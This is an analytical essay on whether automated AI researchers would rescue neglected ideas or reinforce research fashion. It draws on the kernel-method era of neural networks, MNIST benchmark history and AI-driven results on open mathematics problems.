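# Whether automated AI researchers would revive neglected ideas or reinforce research fashion

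## The two predictions and the background to them

An automated AI researcher is an AI system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and interprets the results in AI research with little human direction. Such systems make research labor cheap, and there are two opposed predictions about how this would affect the range of ideas the field explores. The rescue prediction is that automated researchers would explore directions that people neglect. The amplification prediction is that they would concentrate on popular directions even more than people do.

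The standard example of a neglected idea is neural networks. From the mid-1990s to about 2010, most machine-learning researchers preferred a family of techniques called kernel methods, but today's leading AI systems use neural networks. If the field lost years because too few people worked on them, abundant AI labor might prevent the next such delay. It might also prolong the delay if the automated researchers share the field's low opinion of the neglected idea.

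Forecasts of very fast AI progress often assume that AI systems will do much of the research. If a large workforce of these systems only refines current methods, it will speed up progress only while those methods can still be improved. Whether it also finds methods to replace them depends on which ideas it explores.

### Neural networks, kernel methods and the kernel era

Both techniques learn from examples. Take a program that must tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, given a few thousand labeled pictures.

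A neural network passes the pixel values through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by connection strengths, or weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function. A whole layer computes $h = \phi(Wx + b)$, where $x$ is the input, $W$ the weights, $b$ a set of offsets and $\phi$ the nonlinear function. The output $h$ feeds the next layer. Training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the network's errors. Backpropagation makes this practical by using the chain rule of calculus to work backwards from the error at the output and find how much a small change in each weight would change that error. The middle layers come to respond to whatever features reduce the error, without anyone specifying features such as ears or snouts in advance.

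A kernel method starts from a similarity function $k(x, x')$, the kernel, which the researcher picks in advance. A common choice is $k(x,x') = \exp(-\lVert x - x' \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, which equals 1 for identical pictures and falls toward 0 as they differ. To classify a new picture, the program compares it with the training pictures and takes a weighted vote:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \, y_i \, k(x_i, x) + b$$

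Here $y_i$ is $+1$ for a cat and $-1$ for a dog, and training sets the vote weights $\alpha_i$. The best-known kernel method, the support vector machine (SVM), sets them so that the boundary between the two classes has the widest possible margin on either side. Training an SVM can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, as training a neural network can. The drawback is that an SVM's measure of similarity is fixed before training, while a neural network learns its own.

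David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation in 1986. Kernel SVMs came out of Bell Labs between 1992 and 1995. They were part of a wider turn in the 1990s and early 2000s toward probabilistic approaches and big data, which Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* places in an "AI winter" of low interest and funding. Hinton kept promoting neural networks through the kernel era, roughly 1995 to 2010, "despite near-universal skepticism", according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, won the ImageNet contest in image recognition, and the boom in deep learning (neural networks with many layers) began. AlexNet also needed the ImageNet dataset and Nvidia's CUDA platform, which opened graphics chips to other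 kinds of computing, so some of the delay may have had little to do with how much attention neural networks received.

### What an automated AI researcher does

The system works in a loop. It reads earlier findings, proposes an idea, writes code to test it, runs the experiment, compares the result with previous ones and decides what to try next.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe a version they built at Anthropic from the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model. They set their agents the open problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker model supplies the labels. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method closes, from 0 (no better than the weak model) to 1 (as good as training on the true labels). One agent's idea was that the weak model's labels are most reliable where they fit the way the strong model already groups the examples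 internally. The method scores every training example for this fit and trains the strong model on only the better half. The agent sent the resulting predictions to a server outside its control, which returned a score of 0.75. Two of the human authors had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents' best method reached 0.97 after five days and about $18,000.

Companies already use such labor at scale. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, according to company figures cited in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026). Experiments per active experimenter were also at a record high, though extra computing power may account for part of that.

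*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) surveys how well AI systems do research. ScientistTwo, a Google system, improved on the published method in 86 of 107 problems from conference papers, and nine human reviewers judged a sample of its papers to be as good as accepted human papers. The cost averaged about $3,800 per problem in a sample of 33 tasks. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research workflows, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 10% and the newer GPT-6 Astra 65%. Gusev and Bernal Neira also ran groups of agents themselves, giving them only a topic, a folder of papers, some computing tools and an order to keep making progress. Within weeks the agents had produced so many notes, drafts and formal proofs in optimization theory and physical science that the two expect a full review to take them months.

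The same survey also describes a less successful agent. It too ran on Opus 4.8, the model behind ScientistTwo's coding and experiments, but after it worked on open problems for six days, experts rejected both of its papers. Among other differences between the two systems, ScientistTwo's problems came with datasets and a program that scores each attempt, and automated research is strongest where such a program exists. People also still steer most automated research. Every comparable system that Gusev and Bernal Neira reviewed had at least one human-made constraint, such as a problem someone chose or a search space someone built. Present systems therefore provide little evidence of what automated researchers would study if they could choose.

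Besides labor, the loop is limited by experiment compute and research taste. Experiment compute is the computing power used to test ideas, not to run the automated researchers themselves. The Anthropic project needed very little of it, since each training run used small models and took less than two hours. Testing a new way to train a frontier model takes vastly more. Research taste is skill at choosing which ideas are worth testing, and it becomes more valuable as experiment compute gets scarcer.

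### The argument for rescue

The case for rescue begins with a staffing complaint. In alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, Wen and colleagues see "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A field has more directions worth testing than people to test them, so some good ones go untested.
2. Automated researchers make tests so cheap that even long shots become worth a try.
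3. Whoever directs the new labor will spend some of it outside the current fashion.
4. A good idea, once someone tests it properly, gives results that others recognize.
5. Therefore neglected ideas will surface sooner than they would with human labor alone.

The second premise rests on simple arithmetic. If an idea has probability $p$ of paying off, the payoff is worth $V$, and a test costs $c$, the test is worth running when $pV > c$. If $c$ falls by a factor of a hundred, so does the minimum $p$ that justifies a test.

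But $p$ is somebody's estimate, and $c$ includes experiment compute. The complaint about staffing concerns directions that researchers already find exciting, where the estimate is high and the only shortage is of people to do the work. For neural networks in 2000, the estimate was low because most of the field thought poorly of them. Wen and colleagues propose giving agents well-specified problems, which would free people for "vaguer, riskier bets". This could still help neglected ideas, but people would choose which ones to pursue.

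One historical episode is also some evidence against the third premise, though a single case settles little. A history column in Communications of the ACM reports that after the boom of the 1980s, grants became harder to get and attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999. According to the column, AI became *more* pluralistic in those years because loss of faith in the dominant approaches made room for others.

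### The argument for amplification

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform the economy over decades rather than years. They support this partly by claiming that AI researchers herd around popular ideas and explore unfashionable ones too little, as when the field sidelined neural networks. In his slides for the paper, Narayanan puts "herding" first in a list of speed limits that runs from the invention of methods to their spread through society. In a later piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that the AI community "might be particularly bad at finding new paradigms" compared with other sciences.

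All of this is about people. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, likewise describe a human field when they trace its concentration on ever-larger deep learning models to a change, beginning in the 1980s, in what counts as scientific progress. Extending the worry to automated researchers takes several more steps:

1. People already crowd onto popular ideas, so the published record holds far more about those ideas than about their rivals.
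2. AI systems learn from that record what a promising idea looks like.
3. A human field contains people with different training and a few stubborn dissenters, whereas thousands of copies of one model share one set of judgments.
4. Tests and reviewers reward ideas that do well at once, which favors approaches that people have spent years refining.
5. Readers have limited attention, and when papers multiply they fall back on work they know.
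6. Therefore automated researchers will concentrate effort on popular directions more than people do.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *Could AI slow science?* supplies the fifth premise and one related to the third. It suggests that AI could make each scientist more creative but scientists as a group less so, because their ideas would become more alike. It is about people who use AI as a tool, and a field where AI itself does the research could be worse off. DeBardeleben compares the danger to the way a genetic algorithm fails. The algorithm breeds better solutions from a population of candidates, and it fails when selection eliminates the alternatives too early. Every project in a program can look sensible while all of them rest on the same mistaken assumption. Diversity collapse is this kind of narrowing to a few kinds of idea, either across a group of automated researchers or within one long run.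 Wen and colleagues observed it among agents that they had left to choose their own starting points.

The second and third premises are the most open to challenge. The published record includes abandoned papers as well as popular ones, and an AI system may know the abandoned ones better than a busy doctoral student does. Agents are also easier to direct than professors. Nobody could have assigned a hundred professors in 1998 to spend a decade on neural networks, but anyone who runs a hundred agents can assign them to any idea, however unpopular. Amplification is therefore a forecast about how agents behave by default and whether the people in charge will change that default. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

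### Neglected, unpopular, or both

The dispute depends on the meaning of "neglected". A neglected idea receives less research effort than its prospects justify. People often use the word as if it meant "unpopular", but perpetual-motion machines are unpopular without being neglected, because they have no prospect of working.

Marginal reasoning from economics makes the definition exact. Let $e_i$ be the effort that goes into direction $i$, and $V_i(e_i)$ the expected value of what it finds, with diminishing returns. The field does best when an extra month of work would add the same expected value in every active direction, that is, when $V_i'(e_i)$ is equal across them. A direction is neglected when its $V_i'$ is higher than the others'. Even a crowded direction can be neglected by this test, if its prospects justify more effort. The test also excludes hindsight. Whether the field neglected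 neural networks in 2000 depends on what more work could have achieved with the data and computers of 2000, not on their success after 2012.

The definition also allows both predictions to come true together. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, ten of whom work on a neglected idea. Automation multiplies the field's labor by a hundred but halves the idea's share of it, from 1% to 0.5%. The idea now has the equivalent of 500 researchers. Its smaller share counts as amplification, while the fiftyfold increase in work on it counts as rescue. But if experiment compute only doubles, and the idea's share of that also halves, the idea gets the same amount of compute as before, shared among fifty times as many researchers.

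So the answer can differ between stages of research, depending on what is scarce at each one. An overlooked idea must pass through up to five stages.

| Stage | If rescue holds | If amplification holds |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering old ideas | AI systems reopen lines of work that people dropped | They repeat the literature's verdict on those lines |
| Proposing new ideas | Proposals range more widely than people's do | Proposals cluster around current fashions |
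| Dividing effort | Agents spread out over many directions | Diversity collapse sets in |
| Judging and testing | Cheap tests give unpromising ideas a fair trial | Experiment compute goes to ideas that already look good |
| Shifting a field's attention | A strong result draws others to the idea | The result gets lost among thousands of papers |

The rescue prediction has its best chance in the first two stages, reading old papers and drafting proposals, because labor is the main shortage there. Testing is limited by the compute available for experiments, and a field's attention is limited however many papers its machines can write. The middle stage, dividing effort, depends mostly on the instructions people give. An idea can do well at four of the stages and still fail at the remaining one. For example, agents could propose a forgotten method every day, but this would change nothing if the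 program that allocates computing time always rejected it.

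## What held neural networks back in the kernel era

Few people worked on neural networks during the kernel era, and for most of that time computers were too slow to train the large networks that eventually succeeded. More attention could probably have brought the breakthrough forward by a few years, but hardly by fifteen. The rescue prediction relies on an account in which neural networks arrived late because too few people worked on them, which leaves out the limits of the hardware.

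### Signs of neglect

The most direct evidence comes from a 2003 Microsoft Research paper, *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt wrote in it that neural networks had "fallen out of favor" over the previous five years. They added that in 2000 the organizers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS) had pointed out that having "neural networks" in a submission's title correlated negatively with acceptance. The terms SVMs and two statistical modeling tools, Bayesian networks and variational methods, correlated positively.

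The remark does not quantify the correlation, which has more than one possible explanation. Reviewers may have marked papers down for using the term, or the strongest researchers may already have moved to SVMs, leaving weaker neural-network papers. Either way, a doctoral student who wanted a career had a reason to choose another topic.

Later accounts point the same way. In the early 2000s, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun were "among a small group who remained committed to this approach", according to the announcement of their 2018 Turing Award, which Vardi quotes in *The Long Game of Research*. Award announcements tend to stress the winners' persistence, but the location of the revival supports this one. According to *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, the revival took place largely outside the elite AI centers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and its main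 groups were in Toronto, New York, Montreal and Lugano.

Head counts are less clear. Two of the seven members of Manchester University's AI group worked with neural networks in 1994, and a year later the new standard textbook gave them one of its 27 chapters. That is a modest presence, but both figures predate the low point. Falling attendance at AI conferences is even weaker evidence, because the conferences covered all of AI and the decline began when the market for expert systems (programs that apply hand-written rules) collapsed.

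Some researchers kept working on neural networks. In 1996, after successful field trials, Bell Labs' digit-recognition networks went into commercial machines that read checks. Simard and colleagues worked at one of the richest companies in the world. Neural networks were a minority interest, though, and the real shortage was of people working on *deep* networks, the approach that later won. *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (Bengio and LeCun, 2007) observed that the vast majority of neural-network research had dealt with networks with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between input and output.

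### Why the choice looked reasonable

Small numbers alone do not amount to neglect, and a researcher in 2000 had decent reasons to rate the prospects of neural networks low.

Benchmark scores were one reason neural networks were held back. Researchers compared methods on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, lists dozens of results. The results below come from LeCun's group in 1998, an SVM by Dennis DeCoste and Bernhard Schölkopf in 2002, Simard and colleagues in 2003, and *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, by Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, in 2010.

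| Year | Best SVM | Best convolutional network | Best plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.8% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| 2002 | 0.56% | – | – |
| 2003 | – | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 2010 | – | – | 0.35% |

*Share of test digits that each method got wrong. A dash means that the work for that year reported no such result.*

A convolutional network applies the same small group of weights at every position in an image, so a detector for a pen stroke works wherever the stroke appears. A plain network connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next and doesn't share weights across positions.

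In 1998 the best network made about 70 mistakes on a test of 10,000 images, and the best SVM made about 80. Chance typically moves such a count by eight or nine either way, so this was a tie. DeCoste and Schölkopf's SVM then made 14 fewer mistakes than the best network, and a year later a network from Simard and colleagues made 16 fewer than that SVM. Nobody could have concluded from these results that SVMs were worse, and a small test can also rank methods in the wrong order.

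The table also makes neural networks look too good, because it shows what specialists achieved with carefully prepared images. Someone with a new problem would have cared more about how the methods did without that expert work. In that setting, an SVM with a Gaussian kernel got 1.4% of the digits wrong, while a plain network with one hidden layer of 300 units got 4.7% wrong. Adding a second hidden layer only reduced the network's error to about 3%. The convolutional network LeNet-5 did better than the SVM, at 0.95%, but its designers had built it for images. The SVM used no information about how the pixels were arranged, so it would have scored the same if someone had scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way.

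SVMs were also improving quickly. In 1996 Burges and Schölkopf reduced the error from 1.4% to 1.0% by making shifted copies of the most informative training images and training again, since a 7 moved slightly to the left is still a 7. They also worked on the main practical drawback of SVMs, which was that they classified new images more slowly than neural networks did.

### Convexity and guarantees

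The other attraction was mathematical. To train an SVM, one looks for the function $f$ that minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_i f(x_i)\bigr)$$

The first term favors a wide margin between the classes. The second adds a penalty for each training example that lies on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and the constant $C$ sets the balance between the two terms. Their sum is convex, which means that its value halfway between any two solutions is never higher than the average of its values at those solutions. Any procedure that keeps going downhill therefore ends at the lowest value. Two laboratories that train the same SVM on the same data get the same classifier. If it performs badly, they know that the problem is the kernel or the data rather than the training.

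Training a neural network gave no such assurance, because the result depends on the random starting weights and on settings the researcher must choose. Depth made training harder still, because each layer can shrink the error signal that backpropagation sends back through it. If each layer reduces the signal to a quarter, only about a thousandth remains after five layers ($0.25^5 \approx 0.001$), and the first layers barely learn. Simard and colleagues blamed the slowdown in neural-network research on a perception that training required "arcane black magic". They tried to dispel it with a simple recipe that omitted most of the usual tricks, some of which they suspected were left over from slower computers.

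Kernel methods also came with a theory of when learning succeeds. A standard result holds that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{error on new examples} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{h\,(\ln(2n/h) + 1) - \ln(\delta/4)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $h$ is the largest number of examples that the method can label in every possible way, which measures its flexibility. The bound is informative only if $h$ is much smaller than $n$. In a neural network $h$ generally grows with the number of weights, so a network with more weights than examples looked like a mistake. The best network in the table, from 2010, has 12 million weights and had 60,000 original images to learn from.

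The theory did less for SVMs than its reputation suggests. With a Gaussian kernel, the VC dimension $h$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, though later bounds partly fix this by using the margin instead of $h$. Still, SVMs had both a theory and good results. A journal editor introducing Schölkopf's *SVMs* (1998) and its companion essays called the method an "interesting new racehorse in the Machine Learning stable" and picked out one advantage from Schölkopf's overview, that researchers could both analyze SVMs theoretically and use them on real problems.

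Even dissenters like Bengio and LeCun acknowledged that the usual practice of designing features by hand and passing them to a standard model, such as an SVM, often gave quick results from little labeled data. They objected that it would not bring long-term progress, because every new task would need its own hand-made features.

Their technical argument was that kernel methods need a great many examples when the data vary in many ways. A Gaussian kernel gives significant weight only to training examples close to the new one. At a distance of $5\sigma$, the similarity is $e^{-12.5}$, less than four millionths. The method therefore needs stored examples near every case it has to handle. Suppose a cat can appear at ten angles, in ten sizes and under ten kinds of light. That makes 1,000 combinations, and the method needs an example near each one. A deep network might learn to handle angle, size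 and light separately, in different layers, and then combine what it has learned, in which case it would need far fewer examples.

They also had results to support the argument. LeCun (2006) reported in a talk that an SVM misclassified 11.6% of objects in pairs of stereo images, while a convolutional network misclassified 5.8%. This task is harder than reading digits, and the halved error rate is much clearer evidence than anything in the MNIST table, even though it came from the person with the largest stake in convolutional networks. The case for sticking with SVMs, which was strong in 1998, was therefore much weaker by 2006.

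### Gwern's argument that results were waiting for compute

The essayist gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, doubts that attention was the bottleneck at all. On this view neural-network research always had plenty of ideas, some of them decades ahead of their use. It lacked results that would convince an outsider, and the computing power to get them. Gwern describes an "epistemic trap", which runs roughly like this:

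1. A very general method has to learn almost everything from data. With little data and a slow computer, it does worse than more specialized methods.
2. Researchers can improve the specialized methods quickly by building in what they already know about the problem. These methods may stop improving on larger machines, but nobody has the larger machines on which to find out.
3. The general method loses the comparisons and attracts little research, which makes it look more hopeless still.
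4. Computing gets cheaper every year, but with such a poor record behind the method, no one believes forecasts that it will eventually work.
5. At last a single cheap processor is enough to run many failed experiments, find what works and set a record. The argument is then over quickly.

*Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021) independently supports the opening step. It gives the example of a program that looks for cancer in X-rays, where 100 details of the image matter. If a radiologist lists the right ones, a small model learns quickly from them. A flexible model has to find the relevant details itself among a huge pool of candidates, which takes far more data and computation. It overtakes the small model only when data and computation are plentiful and the radiologist has left something out. The article adds that, in theory, improving a flexible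 model's performance by a factor of $k$ takes at least $k^4$ times the computation, or 10,000 times for a tenfold improvement, so the flexible approach will look bad for a long time.

Gwern concludes that no change in the history of ideas would have moved the date by much. If someone had introduced backpropagation in the 1950s, there would have been "little one could backprop over". But gwern grants that researchers with the right techniques could have produced impressive demonstrations on supercomputers quite a few years earlier. They didn't because finding those techniques required running many failed prototypes on the same supercomputers, and nobody would pay for that without a demonstration.

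The 2010 result in the table bears on both claims. Cireşan and colleagues trained plain networks with two to nine hidden layers by ordinary backpropagation. Before each pass through the data they distorted all 60,000 training images slightly, so the network rarely met the same image twice. The one modern ingredient was a graphics card, which ran the training about 40 times faster than the machine's ordinary processor. Larger networks did better, up to a point. The smallest, with 1.3 million weights, got 0.49% of the test digits wrong; the one with 12 million got 0.35%, the best result published until then. (The previous record was 0.39%. The difference is four digits, so "as good as the best" would be a safer description.)

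An old algorithm matched or beat everything else once the hardware was fast enough, as gwern would expect. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms. But there is no sign here of the Catch-22, because the result needed no technique that someone first had to discover through years of failure on supercomputers. Backpropagation dated from the 1980s, and Simard and colleagues had published the distortions in 2003. Cireşan and colleagues asked whether one could simply train really big plain networks on MNIST, and why there was "no literature on this." They answered that deep plain networks had not seemed to beat shallow ones, that error signals fade on the way back through the layers, and that training could take months on ordinary processors.

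The networks' running times allow a rough estimate of how much of the delay came from a lack of attention. The best network took 114.5 hours to train on the graphics card and would have taken up to 190 days without it. The same team estimated that processor cores in the 1990s were at least 20 times slower still, so one training run would have taken about ten years. Splitting a run across many computers was hard because the machines spent too much time waiting for one another. Even the smallest network, which already outperformed DeCoste and Schölkopf's SVM, would have taken about two years.

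So enthusiasm could not have produced this result in 1998. By 2005 or so, a patient believer could have trained the small network in a few months. On this estimate, a lack of attention delayed progress on digit recognition by perhaps five years, and slow computers account for the rest of the delay. The estimate assumes the 2010 recipe, though, and a larger community might have found one that needed less computation. Simard and colleagues reached 0.4% error in 2003 with a convolutional network on ordinary hardware, and few people followed them.

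In 2011 the same laboratory averaged several networks and reached a 0.31% error rate on MNIST. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) noted that the last substantial improvement by anyone else had come seven years earlier. Convolutional networks on graphics cards also set records that year on two collections of object images, NORB and CIFAR10 (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011, *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*). The networks learned all their features from the data.

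### Hardware and data from outside the field

Graphics cards and large datasets are the main rival explanations of the delay, and neither owed much to how many people studied neural networks. Manufacturers developed the cards for video games. Until Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, anyone who wanted to train a network on one had to rewrite the calculation as a series of drawing operations, and the few who tried in 2005 got only modest speedups. Thompson and colleagues estimate that computers became about ten million times faster between the first artificial neural network, in 1958, and the return to deep learning in the late 2000s. Large datasets matter more for photographs than for digits. Researchers can make endless new digit images by distorting existing ones, but they can't turn a picture of a cat into one of a bus that way. ImageNet has more than 14 million labeled images, over 200 times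 as many as the digit dataset MNIST. Vardi credits the breakthrough to the combination of better algorithms, graphics cards and large datasets. Because these came together within a few years, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

### Three ways the kernel era could have gone differently

"More attention" can mean more people or a better opinion of the idea, and these would have had different effects. A simple formula keeps them apart. Let $L$ be the field's labor and $C$ its experiment compute. Large neural networks receive a share $s$ of the labor and a share $q$ of the compute, and one proper test of them takes $\ell$ units of labor and $c$ units of compute. The number of tests is then

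$$T = \min\left(\frac{sL}{\ell},\; \frac{qC}{c}\right)$$

so whichever input runs out first sets the limit. In the kernel era this was usually compute.

**Adding researchers with the same beliefs** raises $L$ and changes nothing else. If compute is the limit, $T$ doesn't change. Most of the newcomers would have worked on kernels anyway, and the field would have had better SVMs sooner. But extra labor can also make tests faster and easier to run. One member of a team of four wrote the code behind the 40-fold speedup, and such code was hard to write and debug before CUDA. Simard and colleagues thought convolutional networks were unpopular among engineers because they were complicated to program. With many more programmers, someone might have solved these problems a few years earlier, even in a field where most researchers thought little of neural networks.

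**If the same researchers had held different beliefs, $s$ and $q$ would both have risen,** because people who expect an idea to work give it machines as well as time. The supercomputers that gwern mentions existed, but their owners used them for other things. From about 2003 on, a change of belief could have made a real difference, but only if it was the right change. In 2007 Bengio and LeCun saw signs of coming breakthroughs in the recent methods for training deep networks. A prominent method of the time trained each layer separately, without labels, before training the whole network. Three years later Cireşan and colleagues did slightly better on MNIST without this step. If the field had turned to deep networks earlier, it might have spent years perfecting a step that proved unnecessary on MNIST.

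**Giving the same researchers more compute without changing their beliefs** raises $C$, and is close to what happened. Graphics cards became cheap and programmable while most of the field still preferred other methods. A few researchers who believed in neural networks used the cards, and opinion changed after the results came in. The episode shows that compute plus a few dissenters was enough, but not that compute alone would have been, since somebody had to think that big plain networks were worth a week on a graphics card.

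Automated researchers greatly increase $L$. If they judge ideas as the field does, they resemble the extra researchers who share everyone's beliefs, the least promising of the three cases. A million such systems in the year 2000, with the field's opinions and its computers, would mostly have produced better kernels. Their one important advantage over extra people would have been the ability to write fast code with little effort, which lowers $c$ for every idea, popular or not. Ordering them to work on an unpopular idea moves partway toward the case of changed beliefs, but it raises only $s$. Unless whoever gives the order also provides compute for experiments, which raises $q$, the agents will have plenty of time for the idea but no way to test it at the size where it works.

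### The ideas that deserved their neglect

Neural networks are also a biased example, because people talk about them because they won. Suppose that in 2000 AI had 100 unpopular directions, and three of them deserved far more work. Histories of the field would now describe those three. A reader who knew only the histories would conclude that researchers are wrong whenever they neglect an idea, although they had been right about the other 97.

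Artificial life is a candidate for the other 97. Its researchers tried to study evolution and other living processes in software, for instance with programs that copied themselves, mutated and competed for processor time. Interest grew rapidly in the early 1990s, according to Communications of the ACM, and a chapter in a 1996 textbook ranked artificial life with symbolic AI and neural networks as one of the three main approaches to the field. Artificial life then faded as a discipline. It may have been a victim of fashion, but hardly anyone now raises that possibility, because no later success has given people a reason to ask.

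The same bias can also hide mistakes. An idea that would have worked but never got the hardware it needed now looks the same as an idea that was no good. The true number of wrongly neglected ideas could therefore be higher or lower than the histories suggest, and one famous case can't settle which.

Hindsight also makes the early evidence for neural networks look stronger than it was. Gwern, who ignored them along with nearly everyone else, can't recall a single graph of their performance that would have changed an outsider's mind at the time. By 2006, LeCun's object-recognition scores might have been enough. In 2000, there was little evidence beyond a tie on handwritten digits and the conviction of a few specialists, and many ideas that failed have had as much support.

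The rescue prediction therefore has to account for the expense of testing unpopular ideas. If three directions in 100 are good, someone who can't tell them apart needs about 33 proper tests for each good one they find. Cheap labor makes those tests less expensive, and good judgment about which old ideas to reopen reduces the number needed. An automated researcher that gave every abandoned line of work the same amount of experiment compute would eventually find the good ones, but it would spend 97% of that compute on the rest.

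## Whether AI systems can recover overlooked ideas and overturn accepted ones

AI systems have found published results that specialists had lost track of, and in 2026 they disproved several conjectures that most specialists believed. This is the best evidence so far for the rescue prediction. Nearly all of it comes from mathematics, where a proof can settle a dispute, and people had usually written down the question long before. The evidence does not show whether an AI system that held the opinions common among researchers in 2000 would have chosen to work on neural networks.

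### Lost answers and unattended problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester maintains an online database of them. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten that nobody had solved before. According to Live in the Future, Bloom corrected him within days, saying that the model had found solutions already in the literature. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

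The announcement was wrong about original mathematics, but the episode is mildly encouraging about AI systems' ability to find overlooked results. A problem can stay on a list of open problems just because the list's keeper has never seen the paper that solves it. The paper may be old, use different terms, or treat the problem as a side issue. Finding it takes wide, patient reading, which few mathematicians have time for but AI systems can do easily.

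Retrieval alone would have done little for neural networks, though. It works when someone has a definite question and the answer is already written down. Machine-learning researchers in 2000 knew the work on neural networks and thought poorly of it, and a better search would have found the same papers and the same low opinion of them. Retrieval might have helped with details. For example, few people followed up the 2003 recipe by Simard and colleagues, and a system that had read it might have tried it on larger networks before 2010.

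AI systems later began to solve neglected problems themselves. One problem, studied by Henry Yuen, is a clear example of work left unfinished for lack of attention. Suppose two players share entangled particles but can't communicate, and they sometimes lose a certain game. If they play many copies of it at once, how quickly does their chance of winning every copy fall as the number of copies grows? In 2016 Yuen proved that it falls at least at a polynomial rate, and left open whether it falls exponentially. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he recalls that he always meant to return to the problem. He tried GPT-5.5 on it, without much progress. About a month later OpenAI had a proof, which starts where his paper stopped.

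Such attempts are cheap. Willison (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that it solved ten problems for less than $2,000 each, all of which had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. He notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. A larger release in October 2026 gives a rough success rate. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), counts 372 solved problems and says they were under 10% of those the AI was given, which implies a total of more than 3,700. If each attempt costs $2,000 and one in ten succeeds, a solution costs about $20,000, though this estimate combines figures from two separate projects and could be well off. A company with cheap AI labor can accept nine failures for each success even though a mathematician who needs a year for each attempt could not, which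 illustrates the rescue argument's second premise.

### A conjecture that people had tried to prove

By the spring of 2026 these successes had led some people to think that all Erdős problems were easy puzzles that nobody had bothered to try. According to vzocca's *A Discovery by Accident?*, Bloom published a list of his ten favorites in April, partly to correct this impression. One was the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when $n$ points are placed on a flat surface. Erdős conjectured that the number can grow only slightly faster than $n$, as it does when the points form a suitably scaled square grid.

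On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture with an infinite family of other arrangements. Although mathematicians had worked on the problem for eight decades, Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician at Harvard, suggests in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that people probably made less progress because they believed the conjecture was true. Someone who believes a conjecture has little reason to spend months looking for a counterexample.

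The model used existing tools from what The Decoder describes as a distant field. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said that it had not invented anything fundamentally new. Bloom was a little less surprised once he learned that the result was a disproof, and less surprised again when he saw the construction. The absence of a fundamentally new invention supports the rescue prediction, because people can neglect an idea for years while all its parts are available. The record-setting networks of 2010 needed no new invention either.

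### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A more striking reversal came in October 2026, and it concerned an assumption on which many other results in theoretical computer science rested.

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold at once, where each condition involves three true-or-false variables, for example "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_5$ is true". With $n$ variables, exhaustive search tries all $2^n$ possible assignments. Researchers had found faster methods, but the proven running times still had the form $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that there is some $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least $2^{cn}$. A stronger version, SETH, covers longer conditions. It holds that for every $\epsilon > 0$ there is a $k$ such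 that no algorithm runs in time $2^{(1-\epsilon)n}$ when conditions can involve $k$ variables, so exhaustive search is nearly the best one can do.

Nobody had proved either hypothesis. Researchers used them because they lacked the tools to prove outright that a problem is hard. If ETH holds, for instance, there is essentially no faster way to find $k$ mutual acquaintances in a network of $n$ people than the obvious one, which takes about $n^k$ steps. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow conceded that the field couldn't be completely confident in assumptions like SETH, but thought nobody was likely to disprove them soon.

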